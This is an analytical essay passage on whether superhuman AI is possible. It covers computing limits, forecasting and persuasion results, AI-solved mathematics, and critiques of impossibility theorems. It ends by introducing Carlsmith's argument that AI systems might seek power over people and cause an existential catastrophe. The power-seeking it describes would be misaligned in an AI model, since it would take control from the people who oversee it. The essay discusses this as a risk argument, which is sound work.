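| Bekenstein | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits | 2.5 × 10⁴² bits | Roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between neurons |
| Speed of light | c | 3 × 10⁸ metres per second | About 100 metres per second in fast nerves |

The speed of light also leaves room for computers much larger than a brain. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer that wide could have the same internal delay as a brain.

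Probably no one will reach the highest of these limits. To use all its energy for computing, Lloyd's one-kilogram machine would have to turn its matter into something like a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees. Even if it made only one error in 10 billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will reach the limits.

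He also describes a computer made of ordinary matter that stores one bit per atom and performs about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers this to 10³⁹ for a machine that works one step at a time. If each of 10⁴⁰ operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, the machine's heat output would be more than 100 times the power Earth receives from the Sun, so it would have to compute almost without erasing anything. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that this is possible in principle.

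A superintelligence that relied on speed and numbers would need nothing so exotic. The 2,000 expert-level programs in the earlier example, each working 100 times as fast as a person, would do as much thinking as 200,000 brains. If computers were as energy-efficient as brains, this would take 4 megawatts, which one large wind turbine can supply in a good wind. Brains show that physics permits this efficiency, and chips already switch much faster than neurons fire. Setting aside the difficulty of dividing up the work, this is a strong case that such a system is physically possible. It doesn't show that anyone knows how to build one, or that a mind of higher quality is possible.

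### Spare computing power and particular abilities

No machine can exceed the physical limits on computation, but those limits don't show what a machine could achieve within them. Chalmers thought the main bottleneck for AI was finding the right algorithms, and without them a huge increase in computing power can achieve very little. In chess, for example, looking one more move ahead for each side multiplies the work by about 1,000, so a computer 10²⁴ times as fast could look only eight moves further ahead by exhaustive search. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimates that the universe has performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began, which is just enough to count the chess variations in Shannon's estimate once.

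At 10⁴⁰ guesses per second, finding a text whose hash matches a given 256-bit fingerprint would still take about 4 × 10²⁹ years. A clever method might be much faster, but we can't work out from the physical limits whether one exists.

Some abilities depend on information or time rather than computing power. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times as precisely would then extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, however fast the computer. Genewein and colleagues add that rearranging matter takes energy and time. They note that it is hard to work out from these general limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Curing ageing, for example, depends on whether a treatment exists and how long it takes to test, neither of which can be calculated from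 operations per second.

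## How much room is there above human ability?

Even an ideal agent can't beat a person who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly. If most tasks people care about were like this, the best possible machine would be only slightly better than us and would not be a superintelligence. We can't work out how much room there is above human ability from the physical limits on computing, because more computing power doesn't help an agent that already plays perfectly. We have to ask how far people are from the best possible performance on particular tasks.

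### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no mind can differ from ours in kind. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. He compares this with computing. An adding machine can only add, but a universal computer can run any program, so no later machine can do a wider range of calculations. Deutsch thinks people made a similar jump in their ability to explain things. In his view, a machine could make the same jump, but it could then surpass us only in speed and memory, and we can make up the difference by using computers.

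The premise is hard to test because any explanation people have found is necessarily one they were able to find. The closest thing to a counterexample would be a machine that kept making correct predictions by a method nobody could understand, however long they studied it.

Even if Deutsch is right, there may be a lot of room above human ability. Suppose two mathematicians could each eventually find any proof, but one needs a week for a particular proof and the other needs 10,000 years. Both are universal in Deutsch's sense, but only the first will live long enough to find it. The working definition of superintelligence concerns this kind of difference. Deutsch's argument would rule out a machine whose ideas we could never understand, but not a machine that reaches ideas centuries before we would.

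### Speed and the top of the scale

Hutter separates speed from intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, another 2012 article. Imagine a simulated society in which the people and their whole world start to run 1,000 times faster. The inhabitants notice no change, and a proof still takes them as many of their own years as before. An outside observer gets the proof 1,000 times sooner, although nobody in the society has become cleverer. But an agent can often use extra speed to make better decisions. A chess program that can examine 1,000 times as many positions before each move will usually choose better moves.

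Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper bound. It does on the Legg-Hutter score, because AIXI gets the highest possible score. But our world has so little weight in the score that an agent could go from total failure to perfection here and barely raise it. People could therefore score close to the maximum and still be very far from the best possible performance in our world.

Differences between people are more informative, because if ordinary people were close to the limit at some task, the best people could be only slightly better at it. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of "superforecasters", the most accurate human forecasters, by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues. Superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days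 ahead. Regular forecasters therefore had room to improve, though the study doesn't show whether superforecasters do.

### Uncertainty that nobody can remove

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for a low ceiling in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed matters a great deal, but they expect few real-world cognitive tasks to be like it. They think that many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", which they define as "unavoidable error due to the inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon", and that people are already close to the limit this error sets.

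Forecasters often measure error by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the average error is

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

A forecaster can reduce only the part of the error that comes from misjudging the probability. Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and has an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who says 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.22, so even the best possible machine could reduce this person's error by less than 5 per cent.

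Uncertainty that looks irreducible may be partly ignorance. Suppose the favourite's chance of winning is 0.9 in half of a group of elections and 0.5 in the other half. A forecaster who can't tell the two kinds apart does best by saying 0.7 every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.21. Telling them apart would reduce that to 0.17. Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so the claim that people are near the limit is hard to check until someone does better.

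Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that such results can test. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly when the humans work in teams and especially if they have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They add that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

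Two replies reject this view. *AI is not normal technology* counts the predictions as falsified or soon to be falsified. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, which would overturn any list of things AI supposedly can't do. But self-improvement can't reduce an irreducible error, such as the average error of 0.21 in the election example, so the dispute is over which errors are irreducible.

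### Forecasting contests

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest on the website Metaculus, open to both people and AI systems. On 5 September 2026, an AI won it for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. One question was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The winning systems are built on general-purpose language models, which read the news much as a human forecaster does, but faster and more widely.

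In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) wrote that he now thought the best language models were close to the best people at forecasting social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. De Neufville works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July. On its benchmark, AI systems and skilled human forecasters had become statistically indistinguishable.

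The Cup compares individual entrants, and in a field of hundreds the winner needs some luck as well as skill. Metaculus's FutureEval series is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, because it compares teams. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a match between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time.

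The table gives the bot team's average score per question in each season. Zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
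| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer of 2026 and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Choosing good bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points per question.

These results don't refute the forecasting prediction, because a tie is not meaningful outperformance. They show that the bots closed a large gap in about a year. If people are already near the limit set by irreducible error, the bots should now stay level with the professionals. Otherwise, the bots should pull ahead over the next few seasons. The two close seasons so far fit both possibilities.

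Small differences in accuracy can still be worth a lot of money. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Cup, has gained 6 per cent since June on $100,000 of bets in a prediction market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so luck probably played a large part. But steady profits against other bettors would be evidence that the market's forecasts still had avoidable errors.

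The contests also leave out some kinds of forecast that decision-makers often want, such as what will happen if they adopt a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

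### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

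The best-trained human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics themselves. The researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Most later came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

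| Persuaders | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last lead uses only the AI conversations from the same experiment, so the two columns don't always add up to the same total. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The AI's lead shrank with time. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders.

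The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its average number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12. Across all groups, this number predicted well how persuasive a conversation was, whether or not the claims were true.

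This is good evidence for Deutsch's view that machines will surpass people only in speed and memory, at least for persuasion by the models available up to May 2026. The speed advantage was still large enough to beat world champions, and telling the debaters exactly what the AI did barely helped them, because they couldn't type as fast.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

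None of this tests the prediction about self-interest. People sacrifice nothing by changing their opinion of a policy. Donating does cost them money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed an earlier study in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, and objected that people often do this willingly. Hackenburg and colleagues asked for at most a twentieth as much. In a real test, researchers would have to try to persuade people to do something clearly bad for themselves, such as handing their savings to a stranger. No ethics committee would allow that, so records of actual fraud may be the best evidence.

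### Open problems in mathematics

Irreducible uncertainty can't limit anyone's ability to prove theorems, because a proof is either valid or invalid. If people are far below the highest possible ability in any field, the gap should be visible in mathematics.

Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. He then counted how many had been solved over roughly half a century and how many over the last six months. In those six months, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens.

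| Rank | Number solved from 1975 to 2025 | Number solved since May 2026 | Increase in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

Thirty-two of the top 100 problems were solved in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. The new results are also broadly similar in kind to the old ones. Explicit counterexamples, which some mathematicians thought were AI's speciality, make up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300 and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

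AI systems have not solved every problem people have given them. OpenAI posed 4,000 maths problems to an unreleased model and released results on 372 of them on 6 October 2026. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the company didn't say which problems the model had failed to solve. But mathematicians hadn't solved the other 3,600 or so either, so the model's failures on them don't show that people are better at anything.

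The successes were also cheap. For nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates that the computing for a successful solution cost $110 on average, excluding the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, which cost about $2.7 million. He assumes a person would need at least as long as it takes to write a research paper, about four and a half months. The $110 doesn't cover failed attempts. If each of OpenAI's 4,000 attempts had cost that much, each of the 372 results would have cost about $1,200, still far less than a mathematician's pay for four and a half months.

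Genewein and colleagues require an artificial superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts. AI now does this at solving well-known open problems, where it is compared with everyone who works on them. This also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's general expectation that AI would "blow past human performance" at relatively few real-world tasks, though one more such task is compatible with "relatively few". It doesn't affect their predictions about elections and self-interest.

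The new proofs don't refute Deutsch's claim either, because people can study them. The hardest case for the claim so far may be the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found it with the AI model Claude and announced it on 20 November 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that mathematicians expect to spend months learning how it works. Hours after the announcement, another mathematician released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If that proof is correct, humans could solve the problem without AI.

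### From one domain to nearly all

Once a machine is better than people at some task, we don't need arguments from AIXI, evolution or physics to show that such a machine is possible. Its existence shows that it is logically consistent, that the laws of nature allow it, and that people can build it deliberately. Such machines already exist for solving open mathematical problems and for persuading strangers by text, and they may soon exist for forecasting.

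Comparing AI with people who use AI sets no upper limit on the AI's ability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is never more intelligent in any useful sense than people acting with its help, but they also observe that in chess, a person with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. The pair is then about as good as the computer alone. This is why Genewein and colleagues limit their human experts to the tools of 2010.

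The remaining claim is that machines can beat people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Combining abilities may be easier than achieving each one. If a separate system beat people in each of 1,000 fields, a simple program could send every task to the right system, and the whole would beat people in all 1,000. This works less well for a job such as running a clinical trial, which needs medicine, statistics, forecasting and tact at once. Still, the persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments and the forecasting bots all rely on general-purpose language models, so one kind of system already covers very different tasks.

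It is uncertain whether machines can cover the rest. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skills behind the Riemann proof don't extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a formal proof, so a system can make thousands of attempts and learn which ones worked. Nobody can check a peace plan or a way of raising children in that way. People may be just as far from the best possible performance in those areas, but it would be much harder for a machine to learn how to do better, or for us to notice that it had.

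## Has anyone proved that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible?

Nobody has proved that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible, although several people have tried. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts such arguments by their conclusions about human-level language. One conclusion is that no program could produce it. Another is that no program could produce it in a reasonable time. A third is that a program could, but language models can't learn how from a realistic amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments reduce to the third, even when they appear to rule out more.

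### Gödel's theorem and the mind

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, as long as a program can list the axioms. The philosopher John Lucas argued from this in 1961 that minds are different from machines, and Roger Penrose has defended a similar argument since 1989.

Lucas and Penrose argue that no program can do everything a human mind does, because people can always see a truth that a given program can't produce. Suppose a program P prints claims that certain other programs will never stop, and all its claims are true. A programmer writes a program C that checks P's output and stops if P ever prints that C will never stop. If P printed this claim, C would stop and the claim would be false. Since P prints only true claims, it never prints this one, and C runs forever. So we know that C never stops,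 which is a truth P can't print.

The argument assumes that all of P's claims are true. We have proved only that *if* P is reliable, C never stops, and a program can prove the same conditional statement. To conclude that C never stops, people would have to know that P is reliable. Nobody could easily check this for a program as complicated as a brain, and experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on his axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction.

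Gödel's theorem covers only consistent systems, and both people and language models make mistakes. Alan Turing pointed out in 1947 that such theorems don't limit the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to make mistakes.

A machine can also add to its own axioms. Once P has missed the claim about C, a short program can add that claim to P's output, which gives an improved program P′. P′ then misses the corresponding claim about a new program C′, and the machine can repeat the process any number of times. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies this to language models. Each round of training produces a new system with its own undecidable statement, so no amount of training removes them all. But people who learn new axioms are in the same position unless they have an unlimited ability to recognize which axioms are true. Lucas and Penrose need to prove that people have this ability.

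The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. This doesn't show that everyone else is more intelligent than Lucas. In the same way, a machine could be unable to prove its own Gödel statement and still be far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

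Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in 1951. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that people can never solve, but his theorem doesn't determine which is true.

Penrose also proposed a physical explanation of how minds could do what programs can't. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that thinking may be some kind of computation, but not one that a Turing machine can carry out. He suggests that an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity involves uncomputable processes. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that brains use these processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells.

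The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states required would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a brain, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and others calculated times of up to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still shorter than a neuron takes to fire. Even if Penrose were right, human-level AI would be impossible only on ordinary computers, because, as Chalmers replied, an artificial system could use the same physics as the brain.

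### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They claim that a machine with human-level intelligence would have to emulate the human nervous system, and that a computer can emulate something only if people have a sufficiently accurate mathematical model of it. They argue that nobody can produce such a model of the nervous system because it is a complex system whose parts interact in highly changeable ways.

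The computer scientist William Rapaport replies that this shows, at most, the task is impractical with current mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith haven't found a contradiction in the idea of a human-level machine or shown that no other kind of theory could work. Rapaport adds that a perfect model may not be needed.

The weather is a complex system too. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular day three months from now, but it can simulate storms that behave much like real ones. Likewise, a machine that talks as well as a person doesn't have to predict what any particular person will say next, which even close friends can't do reliably.

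A machine also doesn't have to emulate the nervous system. Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines would never master human language. Language models now hold long and varied conversations, and their developers trained them on text without modelling a speaker's brain. This makes the argument's first premise doubtful, though it doesn't show that such methods can reproduce every human ability.

### Averages over every possible task

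People sometimes cite the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, as an argument against any kind of general intelligence. The theorems show, roughly, that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose a predictor sees three bits and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 possible four-bit sequences, and the theorem assumes they are equally likely. After 000, the next bit is 0 in one sequence and 1 in another, and the same is true after any other three bits. So every method of guessing is right half the time, including one that bets against any pattern it finds.

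This result is correct, but almost all the sequences in such an average are patternless. Among sequences of 1,000 bits, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, whatever compression method one uses. Our world is far more regular than a typical sequence of this kind. The Solomonoff prior gives regular sequences more weight, so some predictors do better than others under it.

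The theorems also apply to people. Averaged over all possible sequences, a brilliant scientist predicts no better than a coin toss. People are still more intelligent than coins, so the theorems don't rule out machines that are more intelligent than people. They do show that a learner needs some assumptions about the world and will do badly in a world where those assumptions are wrong. A superintelligence would only need assumptions that fit our world better than people's do.

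The economist Mehmet Ismail proved a different kind of impossibility theorem in 2022, using game theory. It concerns a person and a machine, and it combines four assumptions:

- The machine can't predict what the person will do. This is a weak form of free will.
- The person has access to the machine's strategy.
- The person plays rationally.
- The machine is superhuman, which here means roughly that it outperforms the person at every game.

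Ismail proved that these four assumptions can't all be true, although any three can. Matching pennies shows why. Suppose the person wins when the coins match, and the machine's strategy is to show heads 60 per cent of the time. A person who knows this always shows heads and wins 60 per cent of the rounds. The machine's best strategy is to show each side half the time, and then it only breaks even.

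The theorem therefore rules out a machine that beats well-informed and unpredictable people at everything, but under the working definition, a superintelligence only has to beat people at nearly everything.

The assumptions about people are also doubtful. In 1953, Claude Shannon described a small machine that usually won at matching pennies by finding patterns in people's choices. Access to a machine's strategy may not help people beat it in practice. The code of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is public, but someone who has read it will still lose to it, because no human can carry out its calculations during a game.

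### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more detailed attempt in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, and that some program therefore behaves as people do, but they argue that creating such a program is "possible in principle but provably infeasible".

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behavior and can use any method of learning, including methods nobody has invented yet. Each item of data pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program of at most K bits that picks human-like behavior slightly more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. As a formula, the program A has to satisfy

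$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $s$ is a situation, described in $n$ bits, and $\mathcal{D}_n$ is the source of the data.
- $B$ is the set of all possible behaviors, and $B_s$ is the set of those that are human-like in situation $s$. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing.
- $\epsilon(n)$ is the required advantage over guessing. It can be very small, but it must not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of $n$.

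This is a low bar. Suppose there are two possible behaviors, one of them human-like, and the required advantage is 1/n. In situations of 1,000 bits, a program that is right 50.1 per cent of the time passes. The engineer's method only has to find such a program with non-negligible probability.

The Ingenia theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method solves it in polynomial time, or time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The theorem assumes that some problems in NP can't be solved in polynomial time, even by a method that makes random choices. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it.

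The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must determine which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always gives the correct label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

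Now suppose that someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the method many times, so that it produces many programs.
3. Test each program on new examples and keep the most accurate one.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

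If a perfect program exists, each run has some chance of finding a program that beats chance. Even if that chance is only 1 per cent, the chance that 500 runs all fail is below 1 per cent. If no program beats chance, the runs will never find one. Running the method repeatedly would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which contradicts the assumption, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

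Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that scaling up to human-level situations would take "astronomical" resources, and that today's AI systems are only decoys. They add that engineers can't avoid this requirement by building one ability at a time, because combining the parts quickly would mean solving the whole problem quickly.

### Is human behavior a hard case?

The reduction is valid, but it doesn't support the conclusion about people. Guerzhoy points out that the theorem proves only that some sources of data are too hard to learn, not that human behavior is one of them. The proof labels arbitrary strings of bits "situations" and "behaviors", and doesn't require them to resemble anything a person has done.

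The proof would work just as well if we replaced "human behavior" with "the names of objects in photographs" throughout. It would then seem to show that no machine can learn to name objects in photographs even slightly better than chance, although machines have done so for years.

The cases that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard are unusual. When a perfect program exists in Hirahara's construction, it follows a simple kind of rule, such as "the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in positions 2, 5 and 9 are 1". Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving equations, easily finds a rule that fits the data. The hard part is determining whether a much shorter program could express it.

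Writing out such a rule takes about one bit per position in the string. If the situations are a million bits long, that is 125 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of a modern language model. The engineer fails in these cases only because the size limit set by K is smaller than that. Other hardness results don't have such a tight size limit, but they rely on cryptographic assumptions, and encrypted messages aren't typical human behavior.

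Pointing out that people sometimes encrypt messages would not repair the proof. Encryption would make part of human behavior unpredictable, but the theorem's bar is low, since a program only has to beat chance. If 1 per cent of behavior were impossible to predict, a program that did well on the other 99 per cent would still beat chance comfortably.

A better repair would have to define "human-like" precisely and prove that human behavior, so defined, is hard to learn. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some rules to others. A method that prefers the kinds of rules people follow may learn human behavior quickly even if it fails on arbitrary strings. Nobody has produced a proof that does both.

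NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and the cases that arise in practice may be much easier. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is NP-complete (and therefore NP-hard) to decide whether a network with just two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples. Yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of adjustable weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) makes the same point about worst cases, but adds that the existence of suitable weights doesn't guarantee that anyone can find them. Complexity theory does have some practical implications for the limits of AI, since a good cipher limits what anyone can predict. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, is therefore too strong in arguing that it has none. But showing that a particular task is limited in practice requires evidence that the task is a hard case.

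Evolution offers some evidence that producing human-level intelligence isn't one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process could efficiently produce human-level speakers, then either P equals NP, meaning every problem in NP has a fast method, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Of the two, he finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ. A less drastic explanation is that producing human-level speakers isn't a hard case. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe could in principle hide an unlikely event in our evolution, but it can't explain why nearly every child learns to talk within a few years from limited samples of other people's behavior.

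The theorem's defenders haven't changed their position. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest restated the result without mentioning Guerzhoy's objection and wrote that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release about the paper, van Rooij says technology companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition.

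But van Rooij and Guest allow in a footnote that AI may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". This makes their claim harder to test, because they can call any task AI succeeds at well-circumscribed. A long list of such tasks could cover nearly everything in the definition of superintelligence.

Even if human behavior were a hard case, the theorem would rule out only machines that imitate people. A chess program doesn't have to choose the moves a human would, and the best programs often don't. A superintelligence could likewise find better answers than people do without being able to predict what people would say.

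### When a widely held assumption fails

The Ingenia theorem depends on an unproved assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. Another such assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, a problem that starts with a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" and asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. According to the hypothesis, every method takes exponential time, at least 2 to the power of cn for some fixed number c above zero.

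On 26 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which *The New York Times* described in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that it came with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that one of its models had found the core algorithm without human input. A stronger version of the hypothesis was refuted at the same time.

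The refutation doesn't show that 3-SAT is easy. The table compares three illustrative growth rates for a problem with 10,000 variables, not the running times of the new algorithms.

| Time needed | Steps for 10,000 variables | What it would mean if some method solved 3-SAT this fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to the power of n/10 | About 10³⁰¹ | The Exponential Time Hypothesis could still be true |
| 2 to the power of √n | About 10³⁰ | The hypothesis is false, but P and NP could still differ |
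| n³ | 10¹² | P equals NP |

At 10¹⁸ steps a second, the computation in the middle row would take about 40,000 years, so a method can refute the hypothesis and still be too slow to use on large problems.

The refutation doesn't affect the arguments of Lucas and Penrose or of Landgrebe and Smith, the No Free Lunch theorems or Ismail's theorem, because none of them assumes anything about how long 3-SAT takes. The same is true of Turing's proof about the halting problem and the proof that AIXI is uncomputable.

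The Ingenia theorem also still holds, because Hirahara's proof doesn't use the hypothesis. Hirahara mentions related work by Rahul Ilango on how hard it is to find the smallest formula or circuit that computes a given function. Ilango's proofs did assume the hypothesis, so they no longer show that these problems are hard.

The refutation does weaken the step from "intractable" to "astronomical". For an input of size n, an NP-hard problem could need time proportional to 2ⁿ, or only to n^(log n), which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Researchers often used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue for much longer running times. Without it, we can't tell from NP-hardness alone how long any particular problem will take, let alone conclude that solving it would take longer than the Sun will last.

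In April 2026, the investor Pebblebed called complexity theory "an incredibly strong mathematical edifice" and argued that hard problems would limit AI much as they limit people. Complexity theory includes proofs, but it also relies on assumptions that seemed safe because nobody had refuted them. Hard problems would limit people at least as much as machines, so they restrict what a superintelligence could do without showing that it couldn't surpass us.

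P versus NP remains open. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a blog post from before the refutation, found no viable approach to settling it. According to the post, nobody could even prove that SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, needs more than time proportional to n². If P equals NP, the assumption behind the Ingenia theorem is false. If someone proves the assumption, the theorem will hold unconditionally, but it will still be about arbitrary data, and someone would still have to show that human behavior is a hard case.

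## How much does an argument about AI risk need from possibility?

Arguments that superintelligence endangers people need the premise that superintelligence is possible. They also have to show that people will build such a system, lose control of it and fail to recover, so possibility may add only a little support to the conclusion. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, which offers a way to measure how much possibility contributes.

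### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. This requires less than superintelligence, because the systems need to excel at only some tasks. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

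The probabilities are a forecast from April 2021 about the years up to 2070. Each assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column gives the probability of catastrophe if the premise in that row were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

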